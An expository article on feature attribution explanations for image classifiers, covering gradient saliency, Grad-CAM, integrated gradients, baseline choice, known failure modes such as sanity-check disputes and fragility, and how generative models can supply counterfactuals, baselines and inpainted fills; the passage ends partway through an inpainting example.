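# Using Generative Models to Improve Feature Attribution Explanations of Classifiers

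## What attribution maps and generated variants are

Feature attribution methods explain a single decision of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. Each method produces an attribution map, which gives every input feature (a pixel, a region, a word) a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the original. Researchers have begun to pair these maps with generative models, which are trained to produce realistic new data. The generative model makes altered versions of the input, and the classifier processes those as well. Researchers hope the altered versions will show which properties of the highlighted region mattered, since a heatmap does not.

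A classifier for eye disease illustrates the gap. Diabetic macular edema is a thickening of the macula, the central part of the retina, and a leading cause of preventable blindness. A three-dimensional scan diagnoses it reliably, but screening programmes mostly use flat photographs, in which doctors look for hard exudates, yellow fatty deposits that often accompany the thickening. *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation* (Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan et al., 2020) compared two neural networks of the same design that took photographs as input. One learned from doctors' gradings of photographs, the other from doctors' gradings of scans. The network trained on scan gradings ranked a random diseased eye above a random healthy one 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85), against 74% for the other. The photographs evidently contained a sign of the disease that specialists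 had missed.

An attribution map showed only where the sign was. The map's high scores fell on the exudates for the network trained on photograph gradings, and centred on the fovea, the small pit in the middle of the macula, for the network trained on scans. Retraining on cropped photographs also pointed to the fovea. But every retina has a fovea, healthy or not, and the map did not show whether the fovea's colour, brightness or fine texture had changed the output. A doctor who already knows that edema affects the macula learns very little from such a map.

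### Scores from gradients

The classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each colour value of each pixel. It computes a score for each class, and a final softmax step converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Attribution methods explain the score $f(x)$ of one class at a time, usually the top-scoring one. Some methods explain the class's probability instead, using the same formulas.

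The simplest map is gradient saliency, the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature:

$$\text{saliency}_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes how to make a gradient map by running the image through the network, computing the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, and drawing the result. A positive value at pixel $x_i$ means that slightly increasing $x_i$ would raise the score. Some authors plot the absolute value, which hides the direction. Chang, Creager and colleagues, in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, call the gradient map "a sort of instantaneous counterfactual", which is apt because it concerns only infinitesimal changes to the image.

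Input times gradient multiplies that derivative by the feature's own value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models. If $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, the derivative is $w_i$, so the product is $w_ix_i$, which is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. For a curved function, the product only approximates the feature's contribution, sometimes poorly.

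Grad-CAM, the method behind the retina maps, stops the gradient partway. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$ whose entries are large wherever some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such stack, averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and adds up the weighted grids:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

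Here $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, which is why its maps look like soft blobs.

Gradients have a well-known weakness called saturation, where a feature that affected the output can still have a gradient of 0. For example, the function $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at $x = 2$. Its gradient there is 0, so both gradient saliency and input times gradient give the feature no credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function, written as the network $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, to motivate integrated gradients (IG).

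IG needs a second input, the baseline $x'$, with which it compares the input that it explains. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For $\min(x, 1)$ with baseline 0 and input $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a credit of ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

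That agreement is no accident. IG satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the difference in output between input and baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x; x') = f(x) - f(x')$$

The proof starts from the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, which is the sum, over all features, of each gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating this rate along the whole line gives the total change in $f$. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5%. They advise checking that the scores add up to the total change, and using more points if they don't.

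### Who gets the credit

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For example, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ has an output of 2 at the input (1, 2). Its derivative is $x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1$ with respect to $x_2$.

The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The first feature changes by 1 with an average gradient of 1, and the second changes by 2 with an average gradient of ½, so each gets a credit of 1. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature doesn't change, so its credit is 0. The second changes by 2 with a constant gradient of 1, so it gets the full credit of 2.

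| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG from (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The input times gradient attributions sum to 4, but the output is only 2. The two IG rows are both complete and correct. One is for the difference between the output and its value at (0, 0), and the other is for the difference between the output and its value at (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same function at (1, 1) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to argue that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong. Attributions depend on the baseline, so a map is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

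For images, the usual baseline is solid black. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because a black image contains no objects and an object classifier's output for it is close to zero. They want a baseline that carries no signal, so that everything in the map comes from the input. However, the formula gives any pixel that is already black a score of zero, regardless of its role in the picture.

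The route matters as well as the starting point. Go from (0, 0) to (1, 2) by raising $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterwards, and all the credit goes to $x_2$, because changing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still 0. Reverse the order and $x_1$ gets it all. For any smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ from baseline to input, the general formula is

$$\text{IG}^{\gamma}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

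and completeness holds along every such path. What singles out the straight line is symmetry. It is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features that play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in both the input and the baseline. That is a good mathematical reason to prefer it. It has no bearing on whether the points along the line resemble anything the classifier has met before.

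### Realistic and unrealistic inputs

Nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible grids, and the part that contains realistic inputs is usually called the data manifold. An off-distribution input is unlike the data the classifier was trained on. Training did not constrain the classifier's behaviour on such inputs, so its output may be erratic.

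When a method compares an input with an altered version of it, the altered version can lie off the manifold, and the method gives no warning when it does. Suppose that in some dataset $x_2$ is always twice $x_1$. Then (0, 0) and (1, 2) are both possible inputs, but (1, 0) never occurs, and an attribution that uses it as a baseline depends on what the classifier happens to output for an impossible input. Equivalent examples in images are a photograph with a grey square pasted over it and the nearly black pictures at the start of the straight IG path.

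The most common tests of attribution maps, the deletion and insertion scores, also use off-distribution inputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed these scores in *RISE* to replace comparing maps with outlines that people had drawn around objects. They objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, so comparison with an outline of the car would penalise a map that correctly highlights the road.

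For the deletion score, a program ranks the pixels by their attribution and sets them to a constant value, starting with the highest-ranked, while recording the class probability. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good, since removing pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. If the probability stays at 1 until 4% of the pixels are removed and then drops to 0, the score is 0.04, while a steady decline from 1 to 0 gives 0.5. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from Petsiuk's group in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the classification.

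The insertion score reverses this process by starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the sharp pixels from the highest-ranked down. It is again the area under the curve, but here a higher value is better. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval patch of pixels on a plain one can look like a balloon. They didn't use blurring for deletion because a good classifier could still infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both choices are workarounds, and the intermediate images still don't look like ordinary photographs.

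### Models that generate realistic data

Four kinds of generative model do most of the work in this field.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, while the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Both improve until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from the training data. A trained GAN produces an image in one quick pass, but GANs tend to be specialized. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) criticize GAN-based explanations for mostly being limited to single subjects, such as faces, and typically requiring a new GAN for every classifier.

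A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into codes, which are short lists of numbers, and to rebuild the images from them. Its encoder maps each image to a narrow probability distribution over codes, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray far from a standard bell-curve distribution. Because of this penalty, a new code drawn from the bell curve usually decodes to a plausible, though often slightly blurry, image.

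Diffusion models are trained on real images with varying amounts of random noise added, and they learn to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. It can also edit an image by adding some noise and then steering the removal towards a different result. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion use a written description to steer the removal, and they can produce whole scenes as well as single objects. Generation is slow because each image takes many passes through the network.

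Flow models learn a smooth transformation that turns random noise into realistic data. In the classic version, the normalizing flow, every step is reversible, so each image corresponds to exactly one noise vector and the model can compute the probability it assigns to any image. The other three kinds of model can at best estimate this probability. Newer flow models learn which direction to move at each point between noise and data, and work much like diffusion models in practice.

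A generative model's latent space is the space of codes or noise vectors from which it generates images. Nearby points usually give similar images. Averaging the pixels of two face images produces a double exposure, but generating an image from the midpoint of their codes in a good latent space produces a third face that could belong to a real person. Some directions in a latent space also correspond to recognisable changes, such as adding glasses, although a person often has to inspect the results to work out which change each direction makes.

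### Three jobs for a generated variant

The most direct job is to replace a region. To find out how much a patch of an image matters, one can hide it and see how the class score changes, but a grey square is itself a strange new object. Inpainting fills the hole with generated content that fits the rest of the picture. Since many fills would fit, Chang and colleagues average the classifier's output over them. Write $r$ for the region, $x_{-r}$ for the rest of the image and $\hat{x}_r$ for a fill. The class probability without the region is then

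$$p(c \mid x_{-r}) = \int p(c \mid x_{-r}, \hat{x}_r)\; p(\hat{x}_r \mid x_{-r})\, d\hat{x}_r$$

The first factor comes from the classifier and the second from the generative model. In practice, methods approximate the integral by averaging the classifier's output over a few sampled fills. A region matters if this average differs a lot from the classifier's output on the original.

A generated variant can also show the whole input as a member of another class. An altered image that the classifier assigns to another class is called a counterfactual image, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues used such images to learn more than their heatmap had shown. They trained a pair of GANs to translate photographs of diseased eyes into healthy-looking ones and back. Training penalized the GANs when a round trip failed to return the original photograph, which discouraged needless changes. They then applied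 each translation several times to exaggerate its effect. Exudates consistently appeared in translations towards disease and disappeared in translations towards health, as specialists would expect. The area around the fovea also consistently grew brighter towards disease and darker towards health, a shift too faint to notice after a single pass.

The classifier had played no part in training the GANs, so the brightening could have been a real difference between the two groups of eyes that the classifier ignored. To check, the researchers fed the translated photographs to the classifier, which increasingly put them in the opposite class. They also measured the average colour inside ten concentric circles around the fovea and trained a small model on those numbers plus the presence of exudates. This model reached an AUC of 0.82, close to the full network's 0.85, whereas exudates alone gave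 0.74. So most of the predictive signal lies in features that a person can name. The network probably relies on those same features, but a separate model's accuracy can't prove it.

Subtracting the counterfactual from the original produces a map of their differences. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes an early method by Baumgartner and colleagues that took the difference between a medical image and a GAN-made version from the opposite class. They aimed to find every feature relevant to the disease, including ones that a classifier might not use. Explaining a classifier requires establishing which of the differences affect its output.

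Finally, a generated variant can supply the baseline and path for IG. For a diseased retina, the baseline could be a healthy version of the same retina instead of a black rectangle. By completeness, the scores then add up to the difference in output between the diseased and healthy images. On the straight path, every pixel that the two images share gets a score of zero because its value doesn't change. However, the straight path is still a cross-fade, and its intermediate images may not resemble anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey list paths defined by a generative model among the alternatives. Such a path can run through the latent space, so that each step is a plausible retina between healthy and diseased, and the gradients come from inputs closer to those on which the classifier was trained.

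## How plain attribution maps fail

An attribution map can be calculated correctly and still mislead its reader. Integrated Gradients (IG) scores always add up to the right total, but the bright pixels may not be what the classifier based its decision on. Researchers have documented many such failures since 2017. Realistic generated images could in principle fix some of them, but would only move others to another part of the method.

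### Maps that survive random weights

A map that explains a classifier should depend on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* using Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working down from the layers nearest the output. At each stage they recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the original.

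Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should, but guided backpropagation maps did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant of gradient saliency that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. On a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, its maps from the trained weights and from entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in brightness, produces similar pictures without a classifier.

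The maps from IG and input times gradient still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became random, so the rank correlation between signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by values taken from the picture, so the outline remains even when the gradient is noise.

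In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit's shape was still clearly visible in the IG maps.

Anyone with access to the weights can repeat the first test, which should compare signed scores when the method is IG. The problem would remain with a realistic baseline, because IG would multiply the gradient by the difference between the image and its generated counterpart, and the map would still trace that difference after the weights were randomised. A doctor could therefore see a plausible lesion in a map from a network with random weights.

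### The dispute over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned what failing this test proves, arguing that the test images were too simple. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a map from a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps would then look similar because of the task, whichever method produced them.

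One study tested guided backpropagation on tasks where a correct map would look different for a trained network than for one with random weights. In one task, each image joined a picture from one group of classes (such as an espresso) to a picture from another (such as a baboon), and the network had to name only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both halves of the image for the random one. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights.

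Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the measurement. Researchers often compare the two maps, $A$ and $B$, with an image similarity score called SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and the similarity is very low, so the method gets an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient saliency pass.

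Randomisation also leaves a lot intact. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it, so a correct map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If two groups have the same number of activations, but the values in one are at least ten times as large, the smaller values have at most about a 3% chance under random weights of outweighing a positive contribution from the larger ones. Some similarity between the maps is therefore correct, and a method can remove it only by becoming less faithful.

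Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each with blurred copies and recording how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradient saliency, input times gradient and IG, reversing the ranking from the randomisation test. The blurred patches are unrealistic too, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so the occlusion test doesn't settle which ranking is right. They advise using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check, never to rank the methods that pass.

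Recent papers mostly follow that advice. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the test but leaves out SSIM, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the test result depends on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, one map's cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which suggests a failure, but the rank correlation between patches was negative and the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values, since almost any two of them score highly. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can also pass both of the 2018 tests and still be useless for the task at hand.

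### The same map for another class

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but its maps often look the same whichever class they explain. This is because it combines the same feature maps $A^k$ for every class and changes only the weights $\alpha_k$. If most of the active feature maps have large values over a dog's body, many different sets of weights will produce a blob there.

*Robust Explainability* (2021) found that many methods produced similar maps for different classes on the same image. The exceptions were gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, developed a statistical test for class sensitivity. They sampled 1,000 images for each network, kept those the network classified correctly, and made one map for its top class and one for its second choice. Then they measured the overlap between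 the top 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

That standard is lenient, since two random selections of 5% would overlap by only about 5%. Grad-CAM still failed on three of the four ImageNet networks (ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG). It passed on DenseNet, but only when the feature maps came from the right layer. It passed with the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class, but failed with the normalisation layer just after it, where nearly all channels are active.

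Some overlap may be correct, because a network's top two classes are often similar animals and the same snout can be evidence for both. The test can't distinguish correct overlap from the overlap produced by a method that ignores the class. A clearer test is to explain each class in turn on a photograph of two objects, such as a cat and a dog.

Williamson and colleagues propose a correction. Write $\gamma$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps, and $\bar\gamma$ for the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. Their method keeps only the part of $\gamma$ perpendicular to $\bar\gamma$:

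$$\gamma^\perp = \gamma - \frac{\gamma\cdot\bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The method that subtracts shared evidence passed the overlap test on all four networks, though the subtraction gives it an obvious advantage on that test. However, the pixels that separate two classes are not always the ones that contribute most to either. On VGG, hiding the method's top pixels lowered the class probability by 0.132 on average, less than the 0.154 for a competing method called LayerCAM.

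A counterfactual image could address class insensitivity more directly, because it shows the input changed toward a specific alternative class. Turning a husky into a wolf requires different changes from turning it into a cat, so the maps of those changes should also differ. This works only if the generative model changes the features the classifier uses to distinguish the classes.

### Constant shifts and dark pixels

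Suppose a classifier computes $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ from two pixel values. For the input (1, 3), the output is 5, and input times gradient gives the pixels credits of 2 and 3. If we add 10 to every pixel value and adjust the classifier to compensate, it computes $g(z_1, z_2) = 2z_1 + z_2 - 30$. Every image gets the same output as before, so the shifted input (11, 13) still gives 5. But the credits are now 22 and 13, so the first pixel gets more credit than the second.

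Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this kind of shift, a common step in preparing images, to show that many methods assign credit incorrectly. They proposed that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does, a requirement they called input invariance. Gradient saliency meets this requirement here because the derivatives are 2 and 1 in both versions, but multiplying the gradient by the input violates it.

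Whether IG's credits change depends on how the user specifies the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0) in both versions, the credits change from 2 and 3 to 22 and 13, and completeness holds each time because $g(0, 0)$ is −30. If the baseline shifts along with the image, the credits stay at 2 and 3. In practice, many programs subtract the average colour from every image before classifying it, so a baseline of zeros represents muddy grey instead of black. A user can catch this mistake by converting the baseline back into a picture and looking at it. A generated baseline avoids the mistake if it is prepared in the same way as the input.

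A truly black baseline gives black pixels no credit, even when they determine the output. For example, $f(x) = 1 - x$ detects darkness in a one-pixel image, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black pixel is the sole cause of the output of 1, but its credit from a black baseline is 0. From a white baseline, its credit is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1.

In the scans used to diagnose macular edema, fluid appears as dark pockets, so integrated gradients (IG) with a black baseline can hide the fluid a doctor is looking for. The simplest check is to run IG again with a white baseline and see whether the dark areas get high attribution. White isn't a general solution, because it can hide white pixels in the same way.

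A healthy version of the same scan would be a better baseline. It has ordinary tissue where the original has fluid, so the dark pockets can receive credit. Pixels with the same value in both images now receive none. That is reasonable if the user wants to know what separates the two images, but a shared pixel can still matter in combination with a changed one, as $x_1$ did in the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ with baseline (1, 0).

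### Imperceptible perturbations

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that changes to an image too small for people to see can make its attribution map very different without changing the predicted class. The images came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The attack worked on gradient-based importance maps, on IG, and on DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline.

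Small changes can do this because a function can be almost flat in value while its slope varies wildly. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. An attacker looks for a $\delta$ that makes $H\delta$ large while barely changing the output. The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is an extreme case. It never strays more than 0.01 from the straight line $f(x) = x$, but its slope is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 at $x \approx 0.003$.

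Two images that look identical can have different gradient saliency maps because the classifier's slope differs between them. Each map is accurate as a description of a single point, but the conflicting explanations don't help a user who wants to know why the classifier recognises a certain kind of object. Adding faint noise to an image and recomputing its map will reveal some of this fragility, but random noise is unlikely to change the image in the directions an attacker would choose.

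### Gradients that point away from realistic images

The gradient at a realistic image can itself point towards unrealistic ones. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of it does. At any image on the data manifold, the tangent space is the set of directions in which a small step leads to another realistic image. They projected each attribution $E$ onto this space and calculated the fraction

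$$\frac{\|\text{proj}_{T_x}E\|}{\|E\|}$$

which is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one at right angles to it.

Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so researchers trained a VAE to generate handwritten digits from codes of 10 numbers. This let them calculate the tangent space exactly for each 1,024-pixel image. They trained a classifier on the generated digits and measured the fraction of each attribution's length that lay in the tangent space. A random direction would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$. The classifier's gradient averaged 0.31, and input times gradient averaged 0.40. A classifier with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately chosen perturbations, reached 0.68.

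These fractions compare lengths, so if the tangent part is 31% as long as the whole gradient, the perpendicular part is about 95% as long, by Pythagoras. Shown alone, the perpendicular part looked like unrelated spots, while the tangent part often highlighted strokes relevant to the digit. IG scored higher than the raw gradient on all six datasets, even though its path runs through unrealistic images.

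A user can look for this problem by taking a small step in the direction of the gradient and checking whether the image becomes noisier or changes in a recognisable way. A generative model offers a direct cure. If $G(z)$ is the image generated from a code $z$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J^{\top}\nabla f(x)$$

where the columns of $J$ are the directions in which the image moves as each number in the code changes. Those directions span the tangent space, so the perpendicular part of the gradient vanishes. The same idea helps against manipulation. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model only off the manifold to change its explanations, and then undid the damage by projecting the explanations back.

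The part of the gradient that projection discards also reflects how the classifier behaves. Steps off the data manifold can change the classifier's output, and adversarial attacks exploit this. Projection shows well how the classifier responds to realistic changes, but it hides the classifier's weaknesses elsewhere. It also produces clearer pictures, which people may wrongly take as a sign that the explanation is faithful.

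### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). One of their measures is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. Williamson and colleagues later used this measure to compare classes. Both maps may be correct, but a user who wants one answer has to choose between them, and the usual scores are little help.

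*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* ranked 11 methods on each of six metrics, including deletion and insertion scores. These are some of the average ranks on ImageNet, where 1 is best:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 3.83 | 8.67 | 8.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Occlusion | 5.33 | 7.17 | 6.83 |
| IG | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
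| Gradient saliency | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 |

Guided backpropagation, which did badly on the randomisation test, has the best average of all 11 methods on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-Base. It does badly on ViT-Base because that model is a transformer with no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method's deletion and insertion scores are identical to those of gradient saliency. The averages also hide large conflicts between metrics. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165). On microscope images of blood cells, it has the worst score on both. Two of the six metrics have the same values in every row, so the averages in effect count one metric twice.

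Even a single method can give different maps for the same input and classifier. *SAM* (2020) studied seven methods and found that changing their settings could change their maps a lot. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, gives a different map when the user changes only the random seed.

A better formula can't remove all of these failures. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, which differs from IG's completeness. The computer-checked proof uses little more than the contradiction in the following example. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal. One training run may produce a classifier that relies on the first pixel, and another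 run an equally accurate classifier that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both classifiers must change between them, so a stable ranking must either be wrong about one of them or declare a tie, which makes it incomplete.

A user can expose disagreement between attribution maps by running two methods, or one method with two seeds. Realistic variants of the input could help the user choose between the maps, though they won't make the methods agree. If two maps highlight different regions, the user can replace each region with a realistic fill and see which replacement changes the classifier's output more.

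### Cues that nobody was looking for

Attribution maps can fail to reveal a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data but has nothing to do with it. They work well in demonstrations, where everyone already knows about the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would expose a cue that the user didn't know about. They planted artificial cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting classifiers relied on them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Attribution maps also raised false alarms, appearing to show reliance on cues that the classifier didn't use.

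The map for a classifier that relies on background blur may highlight the background, but because blur has no location of its own, the map looks much like one for a classifier that relies on grass. Cues that overlap with the object, such as the brightness of the fovea in the retinal photographs, are no easier to identify.

High scores can also mislead when a feature only helps cancel part of another. Suppose $x_1$ contains a useful signal plus a watermark, and $x_2$ contains only the watermark. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2$ to remove the watermark, so $x_2$ gets a sizeable score even though the classifier doesn't treat the watermark as evidence for the class.

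*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested standard attribution methods on detectors of AI-generated images, a task where people often don't know the cues in advance, and reported a negative result. The paper limits that conclusion to this task and notes that several methods do beat a random baseline on photographs of objects. It also warns that papers on detection typically show a few maps as illustration, so readers can't tell an informative map from one that merely favours certain parts of the image.

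Users are unlikely to notice this failure because they don't know what they are missing. Generated images help most here. A counterfactual image can change blur, brightness or texture across a whole scene, and a person can see the change without having thought of it beforehand. However, the generative model must be able to reproduce the cue. A model that never generates blurred backgrounds can't reveal that a classifier relies on them.

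### A limit on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit that applies to a whole family of methods. The theorem makes two assumptions about the method. One is completeness. The other is linearity, which means that the map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps:

$$\Phi(af + bg) = a\,\Phi(f) + b\,\Phi(g)$$

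IG satisfies both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks easily meet this requirement. Under these assumptions, either method can fail to improve on random guessing when a user tries to infer how the model behaves, for example whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

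Two models can receive the same attribution even when they behave differently at the input. Suppose each model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first model is the straight line $f(x) = x$. The second, $g$, starts at 0, rises steeply to 2 at $x = ½$, and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both change by 1 between baseline and input, so completeness requires a credit of 1 in both cases, even though $f$ is rising at the input and $g$ is falling.

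Someone who sees only the credit can't tell the two models apart. If they answer "rising" with probability $p$, they are right about $f$ with probability $p$ and right about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed without looking at the map. The same thing happens with many features, because when a model is a sum of one-feature curves, IG scores each curve separately, and any of them can bend like $g$.

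IG's credit is a good guide to the slope if the output changes almost linearly between baseline and input, so the theorem doesn't show that IG fails on every network. The theorem doesn't apply to gradient saliency, which isn't complete and gives the correct slope for both models, though only for tiny changes. It still applies to IG with a generated baseline, because IG remains complete and linear. A generated baseline may help in practice if it is closer to the input and the function curves less between them.

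*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because no linear summary can capture a highly non-linear function. Even if the theorem is unsurprising, its practical consequence still holds. The paper also argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions, and that scoring groups of features instead of individual ones can avoid this problem.

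Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then testing it directly by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. They found that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. To learn whether a brighter fovea raises the disease score, one can brighten the fovea in many photographs and record the scores. Altering the photographs is the hard part. Changing one pixel at a time rarely tests anything a doctor would want to know, and painting a bright disc over the fovea makes the retina unrealistic. A generative model can brighten the fovea while keeping the rest of the retina plausible.

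## Removing part of an input by filling it with generated content

To test whether a classifier needs part of a picture, older methods grey that part out, blur it or cover it with random noise, while inpainting replaces it with generated content. The inpainting procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the image into regions, such as overlapping squares or superpixels (patches of similar pixels that a segmentation program finds).
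2. Mask one region or a set of regions.
3. Sample several fills for the hole from a generative model that takes the rest of the image as input.
4. Run the classifier on each filled image.
5. Average the class probabilities.
6. Subtract this average from the class probability of the original image. The difference is the region's score.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 of showing a tractor. Covering part of one wheel with a grey patch lowers this to 0.30, a drop of 0.60. Filling the same area with three different pieces of generated content gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.88. Their average is about 0.84, a drop of only about 0.06.

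The drop of 0.60 may occur because the classifier relies on that part of the wheel. The grey square itself may also have lowered the output, since tractors in the training data had no grey squares on them. The drop combines both effects, and separating them requires trying another fill.

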